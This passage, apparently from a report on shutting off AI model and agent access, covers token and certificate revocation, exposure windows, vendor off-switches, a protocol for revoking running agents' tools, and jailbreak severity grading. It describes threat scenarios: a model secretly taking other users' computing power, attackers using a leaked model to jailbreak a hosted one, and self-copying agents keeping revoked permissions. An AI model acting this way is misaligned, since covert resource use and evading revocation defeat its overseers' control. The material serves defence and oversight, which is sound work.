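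The fallback may have the same flaw as the model it replaces. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a developer discovers that its newest model has been secretly taking computing power from other users' requests. The developer shuts the model down and keeps its earlier models offline until it has tested them for the same behavior. To have a fallback ready when it is needed, a provider therefore has to test it for the dangers it expects and check that it works.

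A provider can use an allowlist to keep the stronger model running only for customers it has approved. An allowlist is much better at stopping banned users from returning than a blocklist, which refuses only the people on it and so lets them back in when they open new accounts. But an allowlist also shuts out every legitimate customer the provider hasn't vetted.

Attackers can still take over an approved account. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to break through the safeguards of a stronger hosted one. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers and safety testers but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those accounts. Some vendors offer protection against stolen keys. According to Ansari, OpenAI lets business customers limit requests on their accounts to listed internet addresses, so a thief would also need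 access to the customer's network.

Vetting burdens honest users. Ansari reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. Some people will refuse to provide these, and others won't have the right documents. A provider that relies more on identity to withdraw access precisely also has to hold more personal data about people who have done nothing wrong.

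### Cloud companies with their own customers

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company, which opens their accounts, issues their credentials and checks their requests. A ban on the developer's own service doesn't close a customer's account with the cloud company. To stop that customer, the developer has to either ask the cloud company to act or withdraw the model from its whole platform. If a quarter of the unsafe use goes through a cloud company, closing the developer's own routes leaves residual access of at least 25 percent until the cloud company acts.

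O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who can reach each model, by what means and on whose servers. They single out partners that hold the model's weights, because the developer can't block those partners' use of the model from its own servers.

A cloud company can also add its own controls. Google checks for child sexual abuse material in images that its customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. For designated advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it keeps logs of prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever the developer's policy. Ansari observes that both companies' rules apply to a request made through Google. That gives a regulator a second place to intervene, but a customer may lose access because of a control that the model's developer did not set and cannot switch off.

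A cloud company's customers can also control access to a model. According to AWS, a business that shares a custom model with several accounts on Amazon's platform can cut off just one of them. A complete withdrawal may therefore require action by the developer, the cloud company and its customer, and some access remains until the last of them acts.

### Checking a credential or letting it expire

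Many services manage credentials with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program sends an access token with each request and often holds a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a standard way for a program to notify the issuer that it no longer needs a token, so that the issuer can cancel it.

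In the final draft of that standard, Lodderstedt specifies that cancellation takes effect immediately but acknowledges that notice may reach some servers later than others. Canceling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same authorization, if the issuer supports this. Otherwise an intruder could keep using the current access token until it expired. The 2013 standard handles one token at a time, which is slow when an attacker has taken over a whole account. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes letting a security tool, for example, send a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user sign in again. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

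Canceling a token has no effect if the server that receives it is never notified. A service can deal with this by checking the token with its issuer at every use or by making tokens expire soon after issue.

If a service checks a token's status at every use, a canceled token fails almost at once. Each check adds the delay of a network request, though, and requires the issuer to be available. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this delay as acceptable in most cases. If one token derives from another, the service can also check each parent in the chain. This lets an operator cut off a whole branch of permissions, but the delay grows with the length of the chain.

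Status checks also reduce privacy, because the issuer can see when and where people use their tokens. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) describes a system for hired drones that avoids this by publishing a revocation list in which each credential has its own position. A server downloads the list once and looks up many credentials in it, so the issuer doesn't learn which ones the server is checking. But the server can't detect a new revocation until it downloads the list again.

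When tokens expire on their own, a server can verify one without contacting any other system. It checks a digital signature, which proves that the issuer created the token but doesn't show whether the issuer has since canceled it. *FirecREST v2* (2025), on software that gives researchers access to supercomputers, accepts this weakness and limits the damage with very short-lived tokens. The system in *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), which controls automated software releases, uses tokens that last 15 minutes and doesn't cancel them once issued. If a manager withdraws approval for a release, the system doesn't issue the next token.

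Long computing jobs can outlast short-lived access tokens. According to *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025), the American physics laboratory limits access tokens to three hours because it distributes them widely with its computing jobs, which exposes them to theft. Longer jobs need new tokens while they run, so the laboratory had to add software to renew them. It keeps the valuable refresh tokens on a secured server and gives users a separate seven-day token for requesting access tokens from that server. Someone who stole a seven-day token could keep obtaining three-hour ones, so an operator responding to a theft has to cancel the seven-day token as well.

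A program that makes ten requests a second needs 36,000 status checks an hour if the service checks every request. With tokens that last five minutes, it needs 12 renewals an hour, but it can keep using the service for up to five minutes after its access is revoked.

### The experience with web certificates

Web browsers have faced the same choice for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the organization that issued the certificate can revoke it, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. Issuers first published lists of revoked certificates. As *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) explains, a browser had to download an entire list to check one certificate. Issuers then began to answer queries about individual certificates, which was more efficient but made browsers depend on the issuers' servers.

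The weakness became important in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many websites and their owners needed to revoke the old certificates. *TLS hardening* (2014) reports that many browsers never checked for revocation. Others allowed the connection when the check failed, as could happen on public Wi-Fi. An attacker with a stolen key who could also block the check could therefore keep impersonating the site.

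Browser makers had a reason to allow connections when a revocation check couldn't be completed. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a measurement that, outside mass revocations, issuers had revoked 1.29 percent of certificates. A browser that refused every connection it couldn't check would mostly have blocked legitimate sites.

One remedy was for websites to fetch a recent proof of validity from the certificate's issuer and send it with the certificate. Browsers would refuse any site that didn't. Researchers tested the issuers' servers and concluded that they weren't reliable enough for this rule. Another study cited in their paper found the servers' response times "quite good", so slow answers may have been less of an obstacle than outages.

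By 2016 the major browsers relied mainly on lists of selected revoked certificates that arrived with software updates, according to *RITM* (2016). Browsers can check these lists without a live query, but the lists grow unwieldy if they have to cover every issuer. *RITM* also describes certificates that expire so soon that nobody needs to revoke them.

An AI provider that runs both the server that issues credentials and the servers that accept them can make every server check whether a credential has been revoked, whereas certificate issuers could not make browsers check. AI providers face the same problem once cloud companies and outside tools accept credentials on their behalf.

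Providers have to decide whether a server should accept a request when it can't check whether access has been revoked. If the server accepts, an attacker may be able to get around a revocation by disrupting the check. If it refuses, an outage of the service that handles these checks cuts off every customer. A provider could reasonably refuse unchecked requests for a dangerous tool and accept them for ordinary chat.

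Some certificates also proved too important to revoke. A few large issuers vouch for most websites, so revoking one issuer's certificate would make browsers reject a huge number of legitimate sites. *PKI Safety Net* calls this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem. A widely used AI model could pose the same problem.

### Working out an exposure window

A made-up example shows the effect of these choices. An attacker begins to misuse a tool at midnight. The provider notices at 6 a.m. and decides at 8 a.m. to revoke access. Just before 8 a.m., the attacker starts an eight-hour job whose permission is checked only at the start. The job runs until 4 p.m., so the exposure window is 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 hours.

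Now suppose the service rechecks the job's permission before each step, but reuses an earlier answer for up to five minutes to reduce the number of queries. The job stops by 8:05 a.m., and the exposure window falls to 8 hours and 5 minutes. Other ways of checking give results in between:

| How the service checks permission | Longest use after the decision | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start of an eight-hour job | 8 hours | 16 hours |
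| Whenever a three-hour token needs renewal | 3 hours | 11 hours |
| Whenever a 15-minute token needs renewal | 15 minutes | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| Before each step, with a five-minute cache | 5 minutes | 8 hours 5 minutes |
| At every use, without a cache | Close to zero | About 8 hours |

Rechecking nearly halves the window. Faster checks would then help very little, because detection takes six of the remaining eight hours. Removing the five-minute cache would shorten the window by about 1 percent, while halving the time to detect misuse would shorten it by three hours.

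A provider can save time by letting an automatic trigger withdraw access, but the trigger may act late if its signal misses most of the failures. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the model that takes computing power, the trouble starts at 1 a.m. and affects about 15 percent of responses. The trigger closes the service to all but approved users once customers mark 3 percent of responses as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad responses, because the rest go straight to other software. Even if people reported every bad response they saw, they would flag just 1.5 percent of all responses. Reports would reach 3 percent only when 30 percent of responses were bad, which in the scenario is around 3 a.m. Approved users keep receiving bad responses until staff work out the cause at about 5 a.m.

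Detection also depends on what data the provider has kept. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but offers an option to retain no customer data. When a provider discovers a flaw, it can't search for earlier abuse in the requests of customers who chose that option.

If servers store a permission for a fixed time, they may keep accepting it after it has been revoked. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that the possible damage grows with the speed of the program making the requests. In five minutes, a program that makes 10 requests a second can make 3,000, and one that makes 100 a second can make 30,000. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations between checks. With a limit of 50, either program could make at most 50 requests on a revoked permission. However, a program that made one request an hour could then use a revoked permission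 for about two days, so a provider would be wise to set a time limit as well.

### What four vendors document

One of the controls in Ansari's September 2026 assessment is an "off-switch and kill-chain". It consists of procedures for slowing a customer's use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, ending the whole service. Ansari gives it the highest of four readiness ratings, "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The documents, most of them saved on May 22, 2026, describe quite different things:

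| Vendor | Documented procedure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A safeguards team can slow, suspend or end a customer's access for breaking the usage policy | Criteria only partly public; no documented appeal |
| OpenAI | Notice by email and on a web page before a model's retirement | Length of notice varies; customers must switch models themselves |
| Google Vertex AI | Standard retirement procedures; consent and revocation terms for designated advanced models | No entry in Ansari's detailed evidence |
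| AWS Bedrock | Standard retirement procedures, with notice and help in moving | Ansari surveyed this vendor in less depth |

Ansari writes that all four vendors have partial procedures, but the summary table counts only two of the three vendors examined in detail, and the appendix has entries only for Anthropic and OpenAI. The table's count excludes AWS, so the inconsistency concerns Google. The safer reading is that two vendors have documented procedures.

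Even those two vendors' procedures serve different purposes. Anthropic's allows it to cut off a customer for misconduct, while OpenAI's covers planned model retirement, which is of little help when an unsafe model must be withdrawn the same day. OpenAI can also suspend users, and O'Brien and colleagues cite its blocking of internet addresses. But none of the procedures Ansari cites covers an emergency shutdown of the whole service or specifies how long a suspension takes to reach every server.

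Ansari also rates how well the off-switch would work against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability. A deployer is a business that runs or integrates the model, and a fine-tuner is someone who retrains it.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
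| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

The rating is lowest for highly capable deployers, such as states, because they can run a model on their own computers, where a vendor's suspension has no effect. A highly capable fine-tuner can retrain a model so that it no longer triggers the safeguards that depend on its behavior.

The fine-tuner ratings probably understate what a vendor can do with a model on its own servers. Fine-tuning a model doesn't give a customer control over the vendor's account system, so the vendor can still suspend the account. Ansari acknowledges that controls outside the model can still work after fine-tuning, and that counting them would raise some ratings. The low ratings apply better to a fine-tuner who also controls the servers.

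All of these ratings are judgments based on vendors' documents, and Ansari carried out no trial suspensions. A second rater checked the readiness of seven of the 20 controls, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

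## Formal models and tests of revoking a running agent's tools

When a provider suspends a user who is chatting with a hosted model, the conversation ends, but an agent is harder to cut off. By the time its operator intervenes, the agent may have scheduled a job for later, given a second agent its own credential and asked a payment company to hold some money. All of these can continue without further output from the model.

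Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's permission in this way. Their list includes child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, retry records, reservations and webhooks (addresses that a service calls automatically when an event occurs). Some carriers are on the operator's machines, while others belong to outside companies, which may check permission when they accept a job but not again before carrying it out.

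### How authority spreads

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces how authority passes from a person to the company running the agent, then to a main agent that plans the work, to its sub-agents and finally to the tools. Information can get lost at each handover. For example, a sub-agent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user who started the task. If that user's permission ends, the tool's owner can't tell which calls to refuse.

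The problem often begins with an instruction such as "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the agent to work out which operations it requires. Surapani and colleagues recommend turning such a request into an explicit record of the permitted operations, recipients and time window, and of how many times the agent may pass its authority on. Each handover should also narrow the authority. For instance, a sub-agent that summarizes documents doesn't need its parent's edit access. A company that follows both rules has less access to revoke and knows where to find it.

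Neither rule helps with agents that a company doesn't know it has. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents", and they often run on keys that employees share. The services they use receive only a generic key, so to stop one agent, the company may have to revoke it for everyone.

### A queued message and a shared worker

In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, a message stays in a queue after the task is canceled, the token is revoked and the program has closed. The counterexample also shows why an operator can't simply shut down everything downstream. In a hypothetical case, a company's finance department authorizes a purchasing agent to buy laptops. The agent reserves 40 laptops with a supplier and queues a message telling a worker program on another machine to confirm the order. The department then discovers a flaw in the agent, so the operator cancels the task, revokes the token and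 sees the agent's program exit. The worker still reads the message and confirms the order, so the company buys the 40 laptops.

Work may continue even after a cancellation is acknowledged. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, relies on the recipient of a cancellation to stop the work. The Agent2Agent standard for communication between agents requires only an attempt to cancel.

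The operator could instead shut down everything the agent's permission had reached, including the worker. But if the warehouse team also uses that worker, under its own permission, to order packaging, shutting it down would stop those legitimate orders too. Leaving the worker running would also be a mistake, because the laptop order could then go through under the warehouse team's permission.

Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping two facts about every job: which sets of permissions would be sufficient for it, and which set it is actually using. Let A be the finance department's permission and B the warehouse's. When the company withdraws A, the result depends on the job:

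| Job | Sufficient permissions | In use | When A ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop order | {A} | {A} | Must stop |
| Packaging order | {B} | {B} | Continues |
| Delivery that either department may approve | {A} or {B} | {A} | May continue after switching to {B} |
| Purchase that both departments must approve | {A, B} | {A, B} | Must stop |

Even if B would have been sufficient, the delivery can continue only if the system authorizes it again under B and switches it over in a single step, without changing the remaining operation or widening its effects. Any further jobs the delivery has started need their own switch, unless the same step covers them.

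According to Zhu and Wang, VERA, a 2026 design by other researchers, removes one link in a chain of delegation but preserves any permission that has another valid source. Zhu and Wang's own protocol adds a way to handle work already under way when permission ends.

### The protocol, step by step

The protocol withdraws one original grant of permission, called a root, and leaves other roots alone. Each root has a numbered period of validity.

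1. **Retire the root permission.** A central ledger ends the current period, say number 7, and moves to number 8. In the same transaction it freezes two lists: the services that work under the old permission can reach, and the messages that those services have sent one another under it.
2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or enlarge any permission under period 7. Moving to period 8 doesn't authorize anything, so the agent gets no new permission unless someone grants it. Jobs that already hold a period 7 permission can still use it.
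3. **Place a barrier at each service that can act.** Once its barrier is in place, a service rejects any action that relies on period 7. The barrier applies at the last point where the service decides whether an action may proceed. Actions accepted earlier stand, but the service must issue a receipt for each one.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the frozen list must have exactly one ending: a listed service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
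5. **Report a verdict.** A separate verifier checks the evidence from all the services and returns *quiescent*, *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both report truthfully that they have no work left while a message is traveling between them. The verifier therefore compares three sets of message identities:

messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a recorded ending

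It compares identities because totals could match by accident, for example if one message disappeared and another arrived twice.

A *quiescent* verdict also requires that, at every service, each action accepted under the retired permission comes before the barrier in that service's own log. Since each service compares only its own events, the protocol doesn't depend on different companies' clocks agreeing.

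The verifier returns *not quiescent* when it has evidence of a specific problem, such as a job that is still open or an action accepted after a barrier. It returns *indeterminate* when evidence is missing or contradictory. If there is a known problem and evidence is also missing, it returns *not quiescent*. Neither verdict changes to *quiescent* just because time has passed or the operator has retried several times.

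### What the verdict covers

Suppose the finance department withdraws its permission at 10:00. At 10:02 the supplier starts rejecting requests that rely on that permission, and at 10:10 the payment company does the same. The supplier accepts an order confirmation at 10:01 and issues a receipt for it, but rejects one that arrives at 10:03. The payment company can still accept a payment at 10:09. The exposure window therefore stays open until the slowest service starts rejecting requests.

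A *quiescent* verdict means the retired permission can't cause any new action at the listed services. It doesn't undo the order accepted at 10:01, which the company would have to cancel with the supplier. Other programs may still be running under other permissions, and the verdict doesn't determine whether the agent has legal authority to act for the company.

If the payment company never confirms its barrier, the verdict stays *indeterminate*, even if nothing happens for a month. Zhu and Wang prove that no checker can do better with a service that neither discloses its pending work nor blocks it, because the evidence available outside is the same whether or not the service holds a delayed payment. A checker that declared the shutdown complete would be wrong if a payment were pending, and one that never did so would be unable to confirm a successful shutdown.

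A single service that doesn't support barriers can therefore keep an operator from ever confirming a shutdown. This is probably the protocol's greatest practical weakness, since an agent may use dozens of tools from companies with no obligation to support barriers. An operator can use its own gateway to block new requests to such a tool, but the gateway can't recall a job the outside company has already accepted. For dangerous tasks, it would be sensible to choose tools partly by whether their owners can confirm that pending work has stopped.

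The proof that the verdict is never falsely *quiescent* rests on nine assumptions, including that the list of services is complete, that every service enforces its barrier correctly, and that nobody can forge the signed evidence. The first may be the hardest to meet in a large company with undocumented connections between its systems.

### The tests of late actions

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases, each starting with an empty ledger. They had specified the correct outcome for each case. The main comparison used a separate worker program that tried to complete an action after its operator had canceled it.

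In each of these runs, the worker first confirmed that it had scheduled the action. It then reported that it was ready, received the cancellation and acknowledged it. Only after that did it try to carry out the action, using the old permission. The runs differed in what the operator had done besides canceling:

| Measures taken | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
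| Cancellation and retired root permission | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retired root permission and barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same three measures, with the ledger restarted | 1 | Rejected |
| The same three measures, with a process that had loaded the old records | 1 | Rejected |

The action and the order of events were the same in the second and third rows. Retiring the permission prevented new grants but didn't stop the scheduled action. Adding the barrier stopped it, so the barrier accounts for the difference.

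The other ten cases tested the bookkeeping. In two, a service was opaque or had no barrier, and the verdict was *indeterminate*. In another two, a job was still open or a message was still in transit, and the verdict was *not quiescent*. One job switched successfully to an independent permission. The system refused another job that needed two permissions but presented only one. All 17 cases ended as specified.

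Zhu and Wang also wrote a second program to check the records of these runs. It shared no code with the first and agreed with it on all 17. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving the sending of a message to after the permission had ended. Each time they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the change, so the checker had to detect that the events broke the rules, and it did so in all 44 cases.

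### What these tests leave open

The tests contacted no outside company. The actions only wrote harmless entries to a local file, and names such as "MCP task" in the test cases stood for types of service. Zhu and Wang say the results don't carry over to real services, each of which would need its own connecting software and evidence.

A score of 17 out of 17 therefore shows that the program follows the research team's own specification. It does not measure how often commercial agents fail, because the team chose the cases and ran each arrangement only once or twice. The second checker is separate software, but the same team wrote it and gave it the expected results for the same 17 cases, so both programs could share a mistake in the specification.

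The tests also covered fewer cases than the counterexample does. The runs without a barrier involved cancellation, with or without retiring the root permission. Zhu and Wang analyzed three other cases on paper but did not measure them: revoking a single token, a process exiting, and deleting everything downstream.

A company deciding whether to adopt the protocol would want to know how long real services take to put up a barrier, how many could list all their pending work, and how often the verdict would be *indeterminate*. A local test can't measure these things, so a trial with a few real tools, such as an email service and a payment processor, would be more informative than many more simulated cases.

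There is some evidence that the underlying problem occurs in software people use. Zhu and Wang cite a 2026 study by Sajjad Khan, *Stop Means Stop*, which measured stop controls in agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. They report that Khan found some work continued after cancellation or a timeout and some tasks ran again, and that he tested a gate outside the agent that blocks late actions. These results support the case for placing the barrier at the service instead of relying on the agent to stop, but the study doesn't test the accounting across several companies.

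### Suspended and retired agents

Surapani and colleagues handle revocation through the agent's identity record, which lists each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A company that revokes an agent's access thus keeps the agent's record, which investigators need to establish what the agent did and on whose behalf. The record could also help an operator find the jobs and credentials that the agent had handed to others.

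Besides misconduct, their reasons for revocation are the completion of a task, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of use, tampering with the agent's memory, and a change of model or instructions. They would also require fresh approval when an agent's tools change. An agent approved to read calendars becomes more dangerous if it later gains access to email or payments, even if its code stays the same.

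The four states show what an operator has decided, but marking an agent "retired" in a register doesn't stop a supplier from filling the agent's order. The scheme would work well with Zhu and Wang's verdicts. An operator could suspend an agent at once, keep it suspended while the verdict was *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*, and retire it only when the verdict was *quiescent*.

### Emergency disablement in OpenPort

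OpenPort, the gateway specification by Zhu and colleagues, governs an agent's access to a single application. It isn't independent support for Zhu and Wang's protocol, because both are among its five authors. An operator can revoke one key or the "integration app", the registered connection that an agent's keys belong to. Either revocation must take effect immediately, including at the address where agents look up the available tools. The gateway must also log the refusals that follow.

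OpenPort's rule on emergencies is weaker. An implementation "should" offer a switch that quickly disables a whole connection during an incident. Internet standards use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that can be set aside for a good reason, so a product could comply with OpenPort without a dedicated emergency switch. Its operator could still revoke the connection through the ordinary controls. A buyer would do well to insist on the switch for tools that can delete records or move money.

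OpenPort also limits how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes. By default, a request to change data creates a draft, which a person has to approve before the gateway acts. An operator can allow automatic execution, but only for a limited time, and the agent's own credentials can't approve a high-risk change. An operator who revokes an agent's access should also reject any drafts still awaiting approval, because approving one later would trigger the action.

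The tests of OpenPort's first release, version 0.1.0, included 20 unit tests, which covered immediate revocation. But the test version keeps its keys in the memory of one program, where a change is easy to apply at once. The tests didn't examine how a service with servers on several continents would get the change to all of them. Fuller tests of the logging rules were still planned, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that this minimal version is ready for commercial use.

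### Agents that are replaced, copied or rolled back

All of these designs depend on identifying the agent, which becomes difficult when it can rewrite its own code, produce several successors or return to an earlier version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what should happen to the agent's permissions in these cases.

In one example, an agent that may spend 100 units of money creates two modified versions of itself, and each passes its safety checks. If each successor inherits the original permission, the pair can spend 200. Revocation can fail if an operator revokes the original agent while one of its successors is offline, and that successor later returns with a saved copy of its permission. If the system recognizes agents by their code alone, restoring an old version can also bring back a permission that the operator had withdrawn.

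The proposed remedy is a ledger outside the agents' control. It gives every new version, or generation, a fresh number and records its complete ancestry. If L(g) is the set containing generation g and all its ancestors, and C is the set of revoked generations, then g may act only if

L(g) ∩ C = ∅

so that no generation in its ancestry has been revoked. Suppose generation 0 splits into generations 1 and 2, and generation 2 later produces generation 3. Revoking generation 2 stops 2 and 3 but leaves 1 running. Revoking generation 0 stops all of them. The operator doesn't have to find a successor that is offline, because the ledger will refuse its next request.

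Ordinary replacement follows a different rule, because otherwise every upgrade would disable the new version. The ledger deactivates the old generation and activates the new one in a single transaction, without adding the old one to C. The two generations never hold the permission at the same time, even if the system crashes partway through.

The new generation can receive only what the old one had left. If generation 0 has used 30 of its 100 units, a single successor gets at most 70, and two successors must share the 70. In the version Zhu and Wang built, two active generations also can't hold the same type of permission. This prevents duplication, but it would be inconvenient for a company that wants several copies of an agent doing the same work.

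A rollback creates a new generation, even if its code is identical to that of an earlier one. The new generation needs fresh approval from someone the agent doesn't control, and the rollback doesn't restore money already spent. An operator can therefore bring back working software without its old permissions. However, someone has to give this approval during an incident, when the operator may be in a hurry to restore service. If the operator has revoked the whole line of descent, the software can return only under a new, independent grant, and only after every older generation has stopped.

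Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions through two separately built interfaces. All 64 results matched their specification, with 28 requests allowed and 36 refused. A checker rejected all 28 altered records. They also connected the ledger to two publicly available systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and reproduced the 32 decisions with each. Unlike the tests of the shutdown protocol, these involved real agent software, but only one modified agent from each system. The test version also didn't verify who sent each request, which a deployed ledger would have to do before it could safely accept an approval.

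## Deciding when to withdraw, who decides and when to restore

A provider that can withdraw access still has to decide when to do so, often at short notice and with incomplete information. O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Each stage depends on arrangements the provider has to make before anything goes wrong.

| Stage | Work in this stage | What must exist before an incident |
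|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Work out how the model could cause serious harm and plan a response | Written triggers, a named decision-maker with a deputy, contracts that allow a withdrawal |
| Monitoring | Watch for the triggers, investigate alarms, pass serious ones upward | Logs, a channel for outside reports, staff on duty at all hours |
| Execution | Contain the harm, tell governments and customers, fix the cause | A tested switch, a fallback for critical users, a notice ready to send |
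| Recovery | Test the fix, restore access or retire the model, review the failure | A test for restoring access and someone with authority to apply it |

### Arrangements to make in advance

A trigger links an observation to an action. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, the developer fears that its model will help more people make biological weapons. The trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until they fix the problem. Since evidence of an attempt may come too late, the developer might add a second trigger, perhaps one based on the model's score on a virology test.

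The decision-maker has to be available when the trigger fires. In the scenario where a model takes computing power from other users, staff finish their analysis at 5 a.m., when the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The leader of the security operations center, which monitors the company's systems around the clock, consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. If the plan had required the chief executive's approval, the model would have kept running while staff tried to get it.

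O'Brien and colleagues describe one way to share the authority to withdraw a system, though they don't recommend a particular division. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line, and Amazon lets customer-support agents remove a product from sale after reports of defects. Sharing the power to stop reduces delay but makes mistaken stops more likely. A provider could let many employees briefly suspend one feature, but let only a few senior people order longer suspensions or decide when to restore access.

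Staff also need practice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training operators on likely incidents, rare but severe ones, and strange behavior that no plan covers. Rehearsals should include using the switch that cuts off access, because the control named in a plan may no longer block every route to the system.

Some customers, such as emergency services, can't stop work when they lose access to a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that their contracts specify a fallback. These customers should also be the first to receive notice that explains the problem and their options for replacing the model. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. A provider can send notices in that order only if its records already show which customers are safety-critical.

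### Automatic and human triggers

A provider can learn of a danger from repeated tests of the released model, automated checks of its inputs and outputs, signals inside the model while it runs, outside researchers, or news and user reports. Someone then has to work out whether each warning was caused by a real incident, an approved activity such as a security test, or a mistake.

An automatic trigger skips this step and restricts access as soon as a measurement crosses a limit. It is most useful when a failure unfolds faster than people can react. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The trigger may also cut off customers over a harmless anomaly. If the provider raises the limit to prevent this, the trigger may miss a real attack. Whatever the limit, it can't respond to a danger that nobody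 thought to measure.

People can recognize dangers that no threshold covers, but they take longer, and staff who see many false alarms begin to assume the next one is false too. Attackers can exploit this by spreading their activity over weeks so that no single day looks unusual.

Security staff sometimes delay removing an intruder so they can find out who it is and how to keep them from coming back. An AI provider that does this leaves a user with access for longer in the hope of cutting it off more completely. That may be reasonable for a spammer, but it would be hard to defend if the user were designing a pathogen.

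O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting the evidence threshold for each response according to its severity. A weak signal might be enough to turn on an extra output filter, while a shutdown would require much stronger evidence.

### A false withdrawal compared with an hour's delay

A hypothetical example shows how a provider could set the threshold. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of withdrawing access over a false alarm, D the cost of each hour's delay when the alarm is real, and h the number of hours staff need to check. Withdrawing first and investigating afterwards costs less on average when

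phD > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + hD)

Suppose a browsing tool is worth $20,000 an hour to customers, and withdrawing it breaks applications that cost them $40,000 to repair. Staff need three hours to check an alarm, so withdrawing the tool over a false alarm costs 3 × $20,000 + $40,000 = $100,000. In a real attack, each hour of delay does $100,000 more harm than the tool's legitimate use in that hour is worth, so leaving it on during the check costs a net $300,000. The provider should therefore withdraw the tool before checking whenever the alarm has more than a 25 percent chance of being real.

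The threshold falls to about 3 percent if an hour's delay costs $1 million and rises to 77 percent if it costs $10,000.

Now suppose the alarm goes off 100 times a year and 10 of those alarms are real. The provider could also suspend the tool for everyone except approved customers while it investigates. If those customers account for most of the legitimate use, this might reduce the cost of a false alarm to $20,000 and still prevent 90 percent of the cost of delay.

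| Response to each alarm | Cost of 90 false alarms | Cost of 10 real attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate first | $0 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Withdraw the tool from everyone | $9.0 million | $0 | $9.0 million |
| Keep it for approved customers only | $1.8 million | $0.3 million | $2.1 million |

Partial withdrawal costs the least of the options in the table, which supports the case for graded responses. But if staff could cut the time needed to check an alarm to one hour, investigating first would cost $1 million a year, less than half as much as partial withdrawal.

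### Grading a safeguard bypass

In practice, the provider has to estimate the cost of delay from very little evidence, and others may disagree with its estimate. The US government's June 2026 order against foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, followed a report of a jailbreak that the company considered minor. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, the company proposed four criteria for grading jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity:

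| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | The method is already public |

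Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker obtains. Ease of weaponization and discoverability indicate how soon attackers could put it to use.

Anthropic followed this with an early draft of a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The evaluator assigns level 0 to a jailbreak with no capability gain. For any other jailbreak, the evaluator adds the four scores to find a provisional level. Evaluators can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

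The score also depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a serious score. One that did so today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This approach sensibly counts only the harm a jailbreak adds, but the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in the disputed case, so the capability gain would be low. A developer that grades its own model has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Outside researchers already complain about how developers handle their reports. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers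 listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee action.

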